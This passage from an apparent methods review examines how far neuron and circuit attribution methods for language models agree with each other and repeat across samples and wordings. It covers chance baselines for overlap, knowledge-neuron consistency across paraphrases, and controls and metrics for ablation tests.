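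A permutation test gives the same kind of answer by simulation. It shuffles which neuron has which score, recomputes the overlap many times, and counts how often the shuffled overlap is at least as large as the real one. Its advantage is that the shuffling can match known restrictions on which neurons the methods pick. If two methods both pick only neurons from BERT's last layer, shuffling across all 36,864 neurons gives an expected overlap of 0.011 neurons for lists of 20, while shuffling within the layer gives 0.13. Using the first figure as the baseline would mistake a shared preference for late layers for agreement on particular neurons.

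Whether two methods seem to agree can depend on the chance baseline, as an example with attention heads shows. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied five models that had to copy an IP address or a domain name from a record in the prompt. One algorithm ablated every head separately, tested the 50 whose removal did the most damage by activation patching, and kept 20. Another removed heads cumulatively, choosing at most 10 from the top 30 in the same ablation ranking. The two sets shared three to five heads (a Jaccard index of 0.12 to 0.20). Because both algorithms started from the same ranking, this is about the overlap expected by chance. If the first had picked 20 of its 50 candidates at random, each head in the second set would have had a 40% chance of being among them, and a set of 10 would have shared four on average, so the overlap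 is no sign of agreement beyond the common starting point. It would look like real agreement if the baseline were random sets drawn from all the heads, since sets of 20 and 10 would share only 0.17 heads on average in the model with 1,152 heads.

### Six methods for linguistic concepts

In the most systematic comparison of methods, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues ran six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, each with 12 layers. Their neurons are the 768 entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. They looked for neurons that respond to linguistic concepts (20 parts of speech, 10 phrase labels and 3 semantic tags) rather than to single facts.

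Two of the methods use activation statistics directly. Probeless takes a neuron's average activation on words that belong to the concept and subtracts its average on other words. IoU finds the words on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and computes the Jaccard index between these words and the concept's words. The other four train a classifier to recognise the concept from the activations. Lasso, Ridge and LCA are linear classifiers that rank neurons by the size of their weights. Lasso's penalty pushes most weights to zero, Ridge's spreads weight over correlated neurons, and LCA combines the two penalties. The Gaussian method models the activations as a multivariate normal distribution, and at each step adds the neuron that most improves classification.

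Fan and colleagues measured agreement between methods because they had no list of correct neurons and the usual test was too easy to pass. That test trains a new classifier on the selected neurons, but for parts of speech in BERT, 30 random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81, and 100 gave 0.92. They hypothesised that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and defined two compatibility scores. AvgOverlap is a method's average Jaccard index with the other five methods. NeuronVote is its Jaccard index with a consensus list, which is built by giving each neuron more points the higher the methods rank it. The scores below are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons of layers 1, 6 and 12.

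| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random ranking | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random ranking scores about as the formula predicts, with an expected Jaccard index that averages 0.020 across selections of 10, 30 and 50 out of 768 neurons. Every method scores higher than the random ranking, and the Gaussian method does so by the smallest margin.

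Only some pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues' summary describes this as a general result. In BERT, Probeless and LCA shared up to 66%, and LCA and Lasso up to 64%, while Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Probeless and IoU shared at most 30%, although both work directly from activations. These percentages are the fraction of one method's top neurons that the other also picked, so 66% corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.49. Agreement, as measured by NeuronVote, also varied with depth. In BERT, LCA's score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

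A method's score in the vote depends on which other methods are voting, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can raise each other's scores. In a small example from their results, LCA scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449 when Lasso was the only other voter. When Ridge was the only other voter, Probeless scored 0.270 and LCA 0.240. LCA and Lasso share a penalty that favours a few large weights, so they will tend to pick the same neurons, whether or not those neurons are correct.

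These results are hard to apply to knowledge neurons because all six methods measure whether activations carry information about a concept, and none measures whether a neuron changes the model's output. Fan and colleagues deliberately left out methods that search for the neurons behind a given prediction, including Dai and colleagues' method.

### Comparisons of scores for a model's output

The highest agreement between two such scores comes from a study of grammar, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). It scored MLP neurons in pythia-1b on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", where the verb must agree with "key". RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 50 would share about 0.02 on average.

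The agreement is strong, but the conditions favoured it. Both scores used the same sentences and the same output, the log-probability gap between the singular and the plural verb. The mechanism was also unusually concentrated by the end of training, when the 16 highest-ranked neurons accounted for about 52% of what a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the measure of necessity, up from 12% early in training. When a few neurons matter far more than the rest, quite different scores should be able to find them.

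Yao and colleagues also compared their usual version of RelP, which blocks effects that pass through later MLPs, with one that includes them. The two versions shared 42 of the top 50 neurons (84%) but only 356 of the top 1,024 (35%). Chance would give at most about eight shared neurons in the top 1,024, so the longer lists still overlap considerably. The overlap probably falls because lower-ranked neurons have small, similar scores, so a modest change in the method reorders them. Changing the reference value had much less effect. Measuring from zero and measuring from the activation on the opposite-number sentence gave the same top 50 in the same order, and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

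Kadir and colleagues scored each coordinate of the outputs of the attention heads selected by their search in two ways. The causal score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the coordinate is set to zero. The information-gain score, which involves no intervention, measures how well the coordinate's value distinguishes prompts about network records from arithmetic questions. The two scores ranked the same coordinate first in one of the five models. In three models, the top-ranked coordinates were different but belonged to the same head, and in one they belonged to different heads. A coordinate's value can differ between kinds of prompt without affecting the answer, so this disagreement isn't surprising. These coordinates are attention outputs, not MLP neurons, and the answer was already in the prompt.

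Two methods can also overlap more with each other than either does with a third. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade texts. They scored the edges of a circuit, which are the connections through which one component affects another. Their main method, PEAP, multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by a gradient at the receiving component. Their variant, LRPEAP, differs only in using RelP's rules for the backward pass. Across ten tasks in two models, the top 200 edges of the two methods had a mean Jaccard index of 0.42, or roughly 118 shared edges. For random sets of edges, only 1% of the Jaccard indices exceeded 0.031 in one model and 0.058 in the other.

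The third method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and reruns the model after each removal to see whether the output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so Feldhus and colleagues ran all three methods on only ten pairs of prompts. The two gradient methods, PEAP and LRPEAP, overlapped at 0.31 in one model and 0.21 in the other. ACDC's overlap with either of them was between 0.02 and 0.05, or about 8 to 19 shared edges out of 200, which is still several times more than chance. PEAP and LRPEAP had overlapped at 0.37 to 0.56 on the full sets of pairs for the same tasks, so their lower overlap here may partly reflect the small sample.

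Comparing whole components instead of edges raised ACDC's overlap with the gradient methods to about 0.30 in Gemma-3-12B, close to the 0.37 overlap between the gradient methods themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B, ACDC's overlap with the gradient methods was about 0.15, compared with 0.55 between the gradient methods. Methods can agree on which parts of a model are involved but disagree about how those parts are connected. Similarly, two methods could well agree on the important layers but pick different MLP neurons within them.

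### Comparisons on factual prompts

Very few comparisons use factual prompts, and there seems to be no published Jaccard index between the MLP neurons that two attribution methods pick for the same fact. Dai and colleagues ran integrated gradients and activation size on the same facts, but they counted how many neurons different facts share under each method. They did not count how many neurons both methods pick for a given fact.

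At least one paper has directly compared integrated gradients with causal tracing on facts, though by layer rather than by neuron. Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt, such as "Ireland", then restores some of the original activations and measures how far the answer recovers. *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, a two-page paper by Chun and Hur, applied both methods to 500 factual prompts in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. Integrated gradients pointed to the earliest layers and causal tracing to layers in the middle.

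Chun and Hur then edited facts at the layers each method had suggested. With ROME, which changes the MLP weights of one layer, the edits succeeded 65.6% of the time at layer 1 and 99.9% of the time at layer 17. With MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, they succeeded 48.3% of the time at layers 1 to 5 and 64.4% of the time at layers 13 to 17. Chun and Hur conclude that editing the layers suggested by integrated gradients preserves unrelated knowledge better, but their figures support this only for MEMIT. With ROME, layer 1 also did worse at preserving unrelated knowledge, scoring 56.9 compared with 67.8 for layer 17.

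The difference in layers doesn't show that either method is wrong. Integrated gradients measured the effect of neurons in an ordinary run, while causal tracing restored ten neighbouring MLP layers at once in a corrupted run. The editing results are not an independent test of the two methods, because Meng and colleagues developed ROME together with causal tracing. Editing a layer can also successfully add a new fact even if the model stores the old one elsewhere.

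For attention heads, Pandere and colleagues compared a gradient score with path patching, which replaces activations along chosen routes through the model. Their prompts contradict a fact that the model knows, for example by naming Tokyo as the capital of Russia. On 20 heads, the Spearman correlation was between 0.62 and 0.85 in all six models, but none of the results was individually significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.42). They had also used the gradient score to choose the heads, taking ten that favour the answer in the prompt and ten that favour the remembered one. If the rankings use signed scores, two methods that place the same ten heads on each side but order them at random within each side would have an average correlation of 0.75. Pandere and colleagues treat the result as corroboration and note that overlap between preselected sets is not independent evidence.

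*Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) works closer to the level of single neurons, using a dataset of claims to fact-check. It compares neuron attribution with a method based on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Neuron attribution selected most of the neurons that the influence-function method found. Checking a claim is a classification task, though, so the model does not have to produce the missing part of a fact.

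*Darkness Visible* compares the top 20 neurons from Dai and colleagues' method with a separately proposed circuit of 27 neurons in the same layer. On 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to the circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. The overlap is large, but eight of the neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, regardless of the answer, so they can hardly be specific to one fact.

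### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Fan and colleagues' hypothesis, that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be the right ones, is an argument with three premises:

1. Each method picks right neurons more often than chance.
2. The methods are looking for the same neurons.
3. The methods would not make the same mistakes.

If all three hold, agreement is very strong evidence. Suppose that 20 of 3,072 neurons are right, and that two methods each list 20 neurons, 10 of them right. If the methods choose independently, their lists share on average five right neurons and 0.03 wrong ones, so a shared neuron is right about 99% of the time. If both methods instead list the same ten wrong neurons, the lists share 15 neurons on average, and five of those are right. The overlap is three times as large, but a shared neuron is right only a third of the time, compared with half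 the time for a neuron taken from either list alone.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about mistakes, which methods that share part of their calculation are likely to violate. Gradient times activation, attribution patching and RelP all multiply the neuron's change in activation, n − r, by some coefficient. If they use the same reference value r, the first factor is identical. Suppose the logarithms of this factor and of two methods' coefficients are independent and have equal variance. The logarithms of the two methods' scores then have a correlation of 0.5, even though their coefficients are unrelated. A neuron whose activation changes a lot will rank fairly high under both methods, whether or not it affects the answer. PEAP and LRPEAP also share this factor, so their overlap of 0.42 can't all count as independent confirmation.

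Two methods can miss the same neuron because they use the same gradient. Gradient times activation and attribution patching, for example, both give a saturated neuron a score of zero. Methods can also miss the same neuron because they share a reference value. Those that compare the Ireland prompt with the France prompt will all leave out a neuron that supports capital cities equally on both. Yao and colleagues found that the reference value made little difference, but they tested this on one grammatical contrast in one model, and facts may behave differently.

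Methods that share no calculation may still be run on the same prompts, so their agreement does not rule out a peculiarity of the data. In Kadir and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B was the only model for which the causal score and information gain chose the same coordinate. A detector that used only this coordinate separated network prompts from others perfectly on held-out data from the original source (an AUC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance), but its AUC was 0.535 on records from an independent source. These results show how reliable the coordinate is as a signal, but not whether the model needs it.

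### When disagreement is not evidence of error

One possible cause of low overlap is that a method fails. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measures how well several methods recover MLP neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had identified as causally important for a set of tasks. Integrated gradients and a new mask-learning method both ranked these neurons highly. But lowering one constant in the new method's optimiser from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ reduced its recall to the level of random lists, and the other mask-learning methods were also at that level. A comparison using the lower constant would have found little agreement because of how the masks were trained.

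The methods may also measure different things, as Kadir and colleagues' two scores do. If so, they need not pick the same neurons, and both lists may be correct.

Redundancy is harder to recognise. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, as in the redundant toy network, one method may list the first and another the second. Kadir and colleagues found that removing either of their two sets of heads did equal damage, although the sets shared only three to five heads. They suggest that several units carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Feldhus and colleagues explain the partial overlap of PEAP and LRPEAP in a similar way. Both explanations fit the results, but two noisy methods would also be expected to overlap little, so low overlap can't confirm redundancy.

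Researchers could distinguish these cases by ablating the neurons that only the first method lists, then those that only the second lists, then both groups together, and repeating this with matched random neurons. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each group can compensate for the loss of the other, and a low Jaccard index is no evidence against either method. Kadir and colleagues list joint and sequential ablations of single coordinates as further work.

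## Whether one method's scores repeat across samples and wordings

Two noisy methods will disagree even if they measure the same thing, so the agreement one can expect between them is limited by how well each method's scores repeat. For example, if each method's scores correlate at 0.5 with its own scores on a fresh set of prompts, and the noise in one method is independent of the noise in the other, the correlation between the two methods will be no higher than about 0.5.

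A score from one prompt describes only that prompt. Researchers usually want something more general, such as how much a neuron contributes to "Dublin" whenever someone asks for Ireland's capital. Call this μ, the neuron's average effect over all such prompts. Nobody can run them all, so the average over n prompts serves as an estimate:

estimate = (S₁ + … + Sₙ) / n

standard error = σ / √n

Here Sᵢ is the score on prompt i, σ is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts, and the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and μ. Suppose two neurons have average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,000 prompts, the weaker neuron gets the higher estimate about 1% of the time. This rises to 24% with 100 prompts and 42% with nine, which is roughly the number of wordings per fact in ParaRel. If a method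 keeps only the neurons that score above a cut-off, a small difference in scores can decide whether a neuron is kept.

### Sources of variation

Scores can change for several reasons:

- **Resampling.** The researcher draws new prompts of the same kind, for example about other countries when looking for neurons that help with capitals in general.
- **Rewording.** The content stays the same but the sentence changes, as from "The capital of Ireland is" to "Ireland's capital city is".
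- **Single inputs.** A neuron's effect differs from prompt to prompt within one dataset. This is the σ in the formula, and adding prompts does not reduce it.
- **Settings.** The researcher chooses a threshold, a reference value and a way of averaging. Adding prompts does not reduce this variation either.

For a single fact, such as Ireland's capital, drawing new prompts is nearly the same as rewording old ones, because the main way to get a new prompt is to change the wording. Most published measurements use tasks with thousands of possible prompts, so they apply less directly to single facts.

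### New samples of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured all these kinds of variation for circuit edges. It studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: working out which of two people receives an object, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. None of these tasks tests factual recall. The paper's main method was EAP-IG, which applies attribution patching to edges and averages the gradient over several steps between two prompts.

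When every edge in GPT-2 Small was patched on each prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Patching measures each effect exactly, so this spread comes from real differences between prompts. Estimating the effects with a one-step gradient increased the relative spread, and the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean.

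To measure the effect of resampling, they used the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They ran the whole procedure on 100 such datasets and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The mean Jaccard index across all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. The index varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the Llama circuits were less stable than those of GPT-2 Small.

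Newly generated datasets gave a higher mean index, 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. This order is puzzling, since new prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones. Differences in dataset size could explain it. The averages also cover different tasks, because they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum bootstrap index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, well above the bootstrap average they measured.

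Part of the instability may come from the score itself, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue. EAP-IG uses the IG-inputs formula, which averages the gradients first. Wu and colleagues replaced it with conductance and called the new method CEAP. They proved that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much each one changes the output, whereas the EAP-IG formula can rank them wrongly. In their counterexample, one branch changes the output by 2/3 and another by 1. The weaker branch's activation moves fastest where the output does not respond to it. Conductance gives the correct values, while averaging the gradients first gives 10/9 and 1, which puts the weaker branch on top. (The paper prints these scores as 10/3 and 3, omitting a factor of 1/3 from both, but the order is the same.)

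To test repeatability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. Across four models, the circuits that CEAP found on different sets overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's did. The proof alone does not explain the improvement, because it concerns whether the scores are in the correct order, and a method can produce the same wrong order on every set.

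Wu and colleagues also examined why a circuit that does well on average can do very badly on single prompts. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness ratio from its ideal value of 1. On one verb-agreement prompt, it was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. The ratio divides the circuit's result by the full model's, so it can become very large when the model barely prefers one answer over the other. If the model's result is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, faithfulness is 3 even though the two differ by only 0.02. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's preference was weak. The same problem would affect a test of neurons on a fact that the model barely knows.

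### Thresholds, averages and reference values

Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the same prompts in the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with a median of the seven. On the year task, the circuit from EAP-IG with summed scores had a Jaccard index of 0.571 with the median circuit. Taking the median score over prompts instead of the sum lowered this to 0.086, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts.

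These circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, so a difference of a few edges can change the index a lot. On the other two tasks, every configuration produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The instability on those tasks is a reason to be cautious about the procedure, but it is little help in understanding how the model does them.

They also varied the reference in GPT-2 Small by adding random noise of different strengths to the token embeddings. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and their overlap was most erratic around 0.2. Not all of this variation should count as error, because a different reference value defines a different effect, so the important edges may really differ. In Yao and colleagues' grammar experiment, though, two reference values gave the same top 50 neurons.

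### When different circuits work the same way

Changing the sentence pattern can change the circuit almost completely. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts with various patterns. For verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the patterns fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different patterns, and that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible. In one case, an intervention based on one prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

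However, the patterns also differ in which noun the verb must agree with: the first in "The book from the libraries", but the second in "The books that the library". Two wordings of the same fact are usually more alike than these patterns are.

Low overlap also doesn't establish that two circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model has to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they are, added a mixed condition, and generated three sets of sequences for each of the five conditions. They then used ACDC, the edge-removal method, to find a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

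Circuits from different sets in the same frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much, at 0.763 and 0.366. Most of the difference between a circuit for rare tokens and one for common tokens therefore also appears between circuits from the same band, so comparing just one of each would overstate how much the mechanism differs.

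Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits on the other bands. They added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band to the edges shared by all conditions. On average, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance. In the largest model, however, circuits from the more common tokens reached only 71.7% accuracy on the less common ones.

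Their explanation is that many circuits can do the same job and ACDC finds one of them. If two edges can replace each other, as in the redundant toy network, a small difference between samples can determine which one ACDC keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules using different components, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

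This experiment covered copying, with a smaller replication on verb agreement, and its edges connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than individual neurons. Researchers could test neurons the same way, by selecting them on one sample of prompts and checking whether they reproduce the answer equally well on another. If they do, the lists of neurons may change between samples because the method is choosing among neurons that can substitute for one another.

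### Split-half tests of single neurons

A split-half test divides the prompts at random into two halves, computes the scores on each, and correlates the two rankings. Scores from the full set are more reliable than scores from either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates their reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. A split-half correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a full-set reliability of about 0.67.

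Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, applied this test to MLP neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 of them, using grade-school mathematics problems as prompts. Mishra measured the importance of a neuron or group of neurons by how much ablating it changed the model's loss over the tokens of its written reasoning.

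| Neurons ablated together | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning can't be measured one neuron at a time, and recommends measuring groups of at least about 100.

The effects of single neurons were too small to measure. Their median size was 0.000024, while a sham change on the scale of a rounding error moved the loss by about 0.0001. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. If rounding adds the same amount of noise to every measurement, regardless of group size, and the neurons' real effects add up independently, then the measured correlation of 0.059 for single neurons predicts correlations of 0.65 for groups of 30 and 0.86 for groups of 100. The measured correlations are lower but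 rise in a similar way, so limited numerical precision might account for much of the result. If so, more precise arithmetic could make smaller groups measurable.

Mishra offers another explanation, that the effects of single neurons cancel out. Ablating a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but when Mishra ablated the neurons separately and added up their effects, the sum was negative for all 50. Cancellation is possible, but a measurement error could also explain the negative sums. Each single-neuron effect is a difference from the same baseline loss, so if rounding made that baseline slightly too high, all 100 effects would be too low by the same amount. Their sum could then be negative in every group even if nothing cancelled.

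The correlation of 0.059 could also arise if the same few neurons stay at the top in every sample while the order of the rest is noise. The negative value for groups of three suggests that the correlations are imprecise. Taken together, the scores did contain information, since ablating the top 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups.

No one has tested whether this result extends to facts. Mishra averaged the loss over all the tokens of a chain of reasoning, so a neuron that matters for only one token barely changes the average. A factual prompt has one short answer, and Dai and colleagues clearly lowered its probability by suppressing small groups of neurons. Single-neuron scores could well be more repeatable on factual prompts, but checking this would require a split-half test on them.

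### Whether paraphrases share a fact's neurons

Dai and colleagues' refining step assumes that different wordings of a fact share its knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on 27,610 facts from ParaRel. For each wording of a fact they selected neurons with Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients and with two other methods based on integrated gradients. They then computed

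consistency score = (neurons selected for more than one wording) / (neurons selected for at least one wording)

They classified a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They also tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons selected for one wording, and measured how well this worked on that wording and the others.

| Measure | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
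| Inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' method | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent facts according to all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Mean consistency score of the other facts, Dai and colleagues' method | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Erasure score on the same wording, inconsistent facts | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Erasure score on other wordings, inconsistent facts | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Erasure score on other wordings, consistent facts | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

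By this criterion, the assumption failed for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b with each of the three methods. The percentage depends on the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues let an algorithm choose the cut-off from the distribution of scores, Dai and colleagues' method gave 59%, 79% and 77% for the three models. Even for the facts that passed, about four-fifths of the neurons appeared for only one wording.

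A fact can have a low consistency score even when its wordings share a small core of neurons. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and the method selects 20 neurons for each, of which four are the same every time and 16 appear for no other wording. The score is 4/(4 + 9 × 16) = 0.03, so the fact counts as inconsistent, because the score depends on how well the complete lists agree. The refining step would still recover exactly the four shared neurons, since it requires only that some neurons recur.

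The erasure results are stronger evidence that the wording matters. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing one wording's neurons scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. These neurons do affect the answer, but mostly for the wording used to find them. Erasing the neurons of all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it also raised perplexity by 105% and lowered the score for preserving unrelated facts from 0.90 to 0.50.

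Chen and colleagues conclude that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They call this query localization and propose that attention selects the neurons for each wording. When they suppressed high attention scores for a given wording, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell clearly, while those of neurons selected for other wordings changed little.

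But another of their experiments suggests that even "inconsistent" facts can have neurons that matter for several wordings. They gave each neuron a new score, 0.7 times its average score over the wordings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation, which favours neurons that matter consistently. Erasing the neurons that this score selected for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 for preserving unrelated facts, and raised perplexity by only 9%. The neurons found with a single wording are still a poor guide to how the model handles a fact in general, so it is sensible to use many wordings and keep the neurons that recur, as Dai and colleagues did.

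### Errors that repeat

If a method selects the same neurons on every new sample, its scores have little sampling noise. They may still be wrong, because a constant error repeats too. Statisticians call such an error bias, and divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Averaging over more prompts reduces variance but not bias. For example, gradient times activation wrongly gives a neuron a score of zero on every prompt where the neuron is saturated, so adding more of these prompts only makes the wrong score look more certain.

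The activation baseline in BERT shows that a poor ranking can be stable. It returned many of the same neurons even for unrelated facts, so it would probably return them again for another wording of the same fact. But setting those neurons to zero hardly changed the probability of the correct answer.

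## What removing neurons can and cannot confirm

A ranking of neurons can be the same on every sample and still be wrong, so researchers check it by changing the chosen neurons' activations and running the model again. Almost any such change alters the output slightly. The interpretation of that effect depends on the comparison group, how the answer is measured, what value replaces the activations, and how later layers respond.

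### Three tests and their controls

Let S be the set of neurons that a method picks out for Ireland's capital. To test whether S is necessary, researchers ablate it and check whether the model stops answering "Dublin". To test whether S is sufficient, they ablate the other neurons under study and see whether the answer remains. The sufficiency test also needs a run that ablates S along with the others. If the model still answers "Dublin" in that run, some other part of the model can produce the answer, so the sufficiency result is no evidence for S. To test whether S is specific to this fact, researchers ablate it on prompts about other facts, where the damage should be much smaller.

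With activation patching, there are more ways to run these tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four designs for circuits, which carry over to a set of neurons like this:

| The model runs on | The experimenter replaces | Expected result if S is the right set |
|---|---|---|
| the Ireland prompt | S, with its activations from the France prompt | "Dublin" disappears |
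| the Ireland prompt | everything except S, with activations from the France prompt | "Dublin" survives |
| the France prompt | S, with its activations from the Ireland prompt | "Dublin" appears |
| the France prompt | everything except S, with activations from the Ireland prompt | "Dublin" does not appear |

Restoring S alone is a less strict test of sufficiency than replacing everything except S. When S is restored, information about Ireland can travel through any later component, including those outside S. When everything outside S is replaced with France activations, that information can only flow through S.

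Random neurons are the most common control, but they are easy to choose badly. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical text activated only hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, so removing a random neuron usually changes almost nothing. If the chosen neurons have activations around 5 and the random ones around 0.05, removing the chosen set will probably do more damage even if the method simply picked the most active neurons. Fair controls come from the same layers and have activations of similar size. Matching them on |n − r| times the length of the output vector is better still, because this product measures how much the ablation changes the residual stream.

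The test prompts should be worded differently from those used to choose the neurons. Suppose none of BERT's 36,864 neurons had any effect on average, but random variation between prompts gave each estimate a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score would still be about 0.04. Ablating that neuron on the same prompts could reproduce the effect, but the effect would average zero on new wordings. Reusing the prompts is especially uninformative for integrated gradients, which can amount to the same calculation as zeroing the neuron.

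*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) measures specificity by dividing the average change in probability for the target fact by the average change for an unrelated one. This ratio can be misleading without the two changes themselves. Drops of 0.20 and 0.01 give a ratio of 20, while drops of 0.02 and 0.0001 give 200, although the second intervention hardly affected the target. The test is also easy to pass because the unrelated fact is a random one of a different type. Removing neurons that help the model recall capital cities in general could leave a fact about someone's profession unchanged. If the target fact is Ireland's capital, a harder test would include the capitals of other countries, which share the relation, and other facts about Ireland, which share the subject.

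The last control is perplexity on ordinary text, to rule out general damage to the model.

### Measuring whether the answer is lost

The same ablation can look severe or harmless depending on the measure. The table below uses a model with a vocabulary of three words, "Dublin", "Belfast" and "the" (as in "The capital of Ireland is the city of Dublin"). Before ablation, their logits are 4, 2 and 2 in the first two rows, and 2.1, 2 and 1 in the last row.

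| Effect of the ablation | Probability of "Dublin" | "Dublin" logit minus "Belfast" logit | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both city logits fall by 3 | 0.79 → 0.26 | 2 → 2 | "Dublin" → "the" |
| The "Dublin" logit falls by 1 | 0.79 → 0.58 | 2 → 1 | "Dublin" → "Dublin" |
| The "Dublin" logit falls by 0.2 | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.1 → −0.1 | "Dublin" → "Belfast" |

In the first row, the top answer changes although the logit difference does not. In the middle row, the probability falls by 27% and the top answer stays the same. In the last row, a much smaller change is enough to change the top answer, because it originally scored only slightly higher than the next one.

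One experiment in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), by the same group as the 2023 paper, measures accuracy instead of probability, because a change in probability may not change the model's output. But accuracy doesn't reflect even a large change in probability unless the output changes.

Another option is the log-odds of the answer:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

If an ablation lowers only the "Dublin" logit, the log-odds fall by the same amount, however confident the model was. Unlike a logit difference, the log-odds also depend on every competing word. In the first row of the table, they fall from 1.3 to −1.0. Researchers still need to report the top answer alongside the log-odds, because a fall of 1 can change the answer in some cases but not in others.

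### Choosing the replacement value

When the replacement is an activation from another prompt, researchers either draw that prompt at random from a dataset (resampling) or match it to the original, for example by changing "Ireland" to "France". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare both options with zero and with averages, and also propose using a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. They argue that replacing an activation can do damage through deletion or spoofing, and that only deletion reflects the component's contribution to the prompt at hand. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

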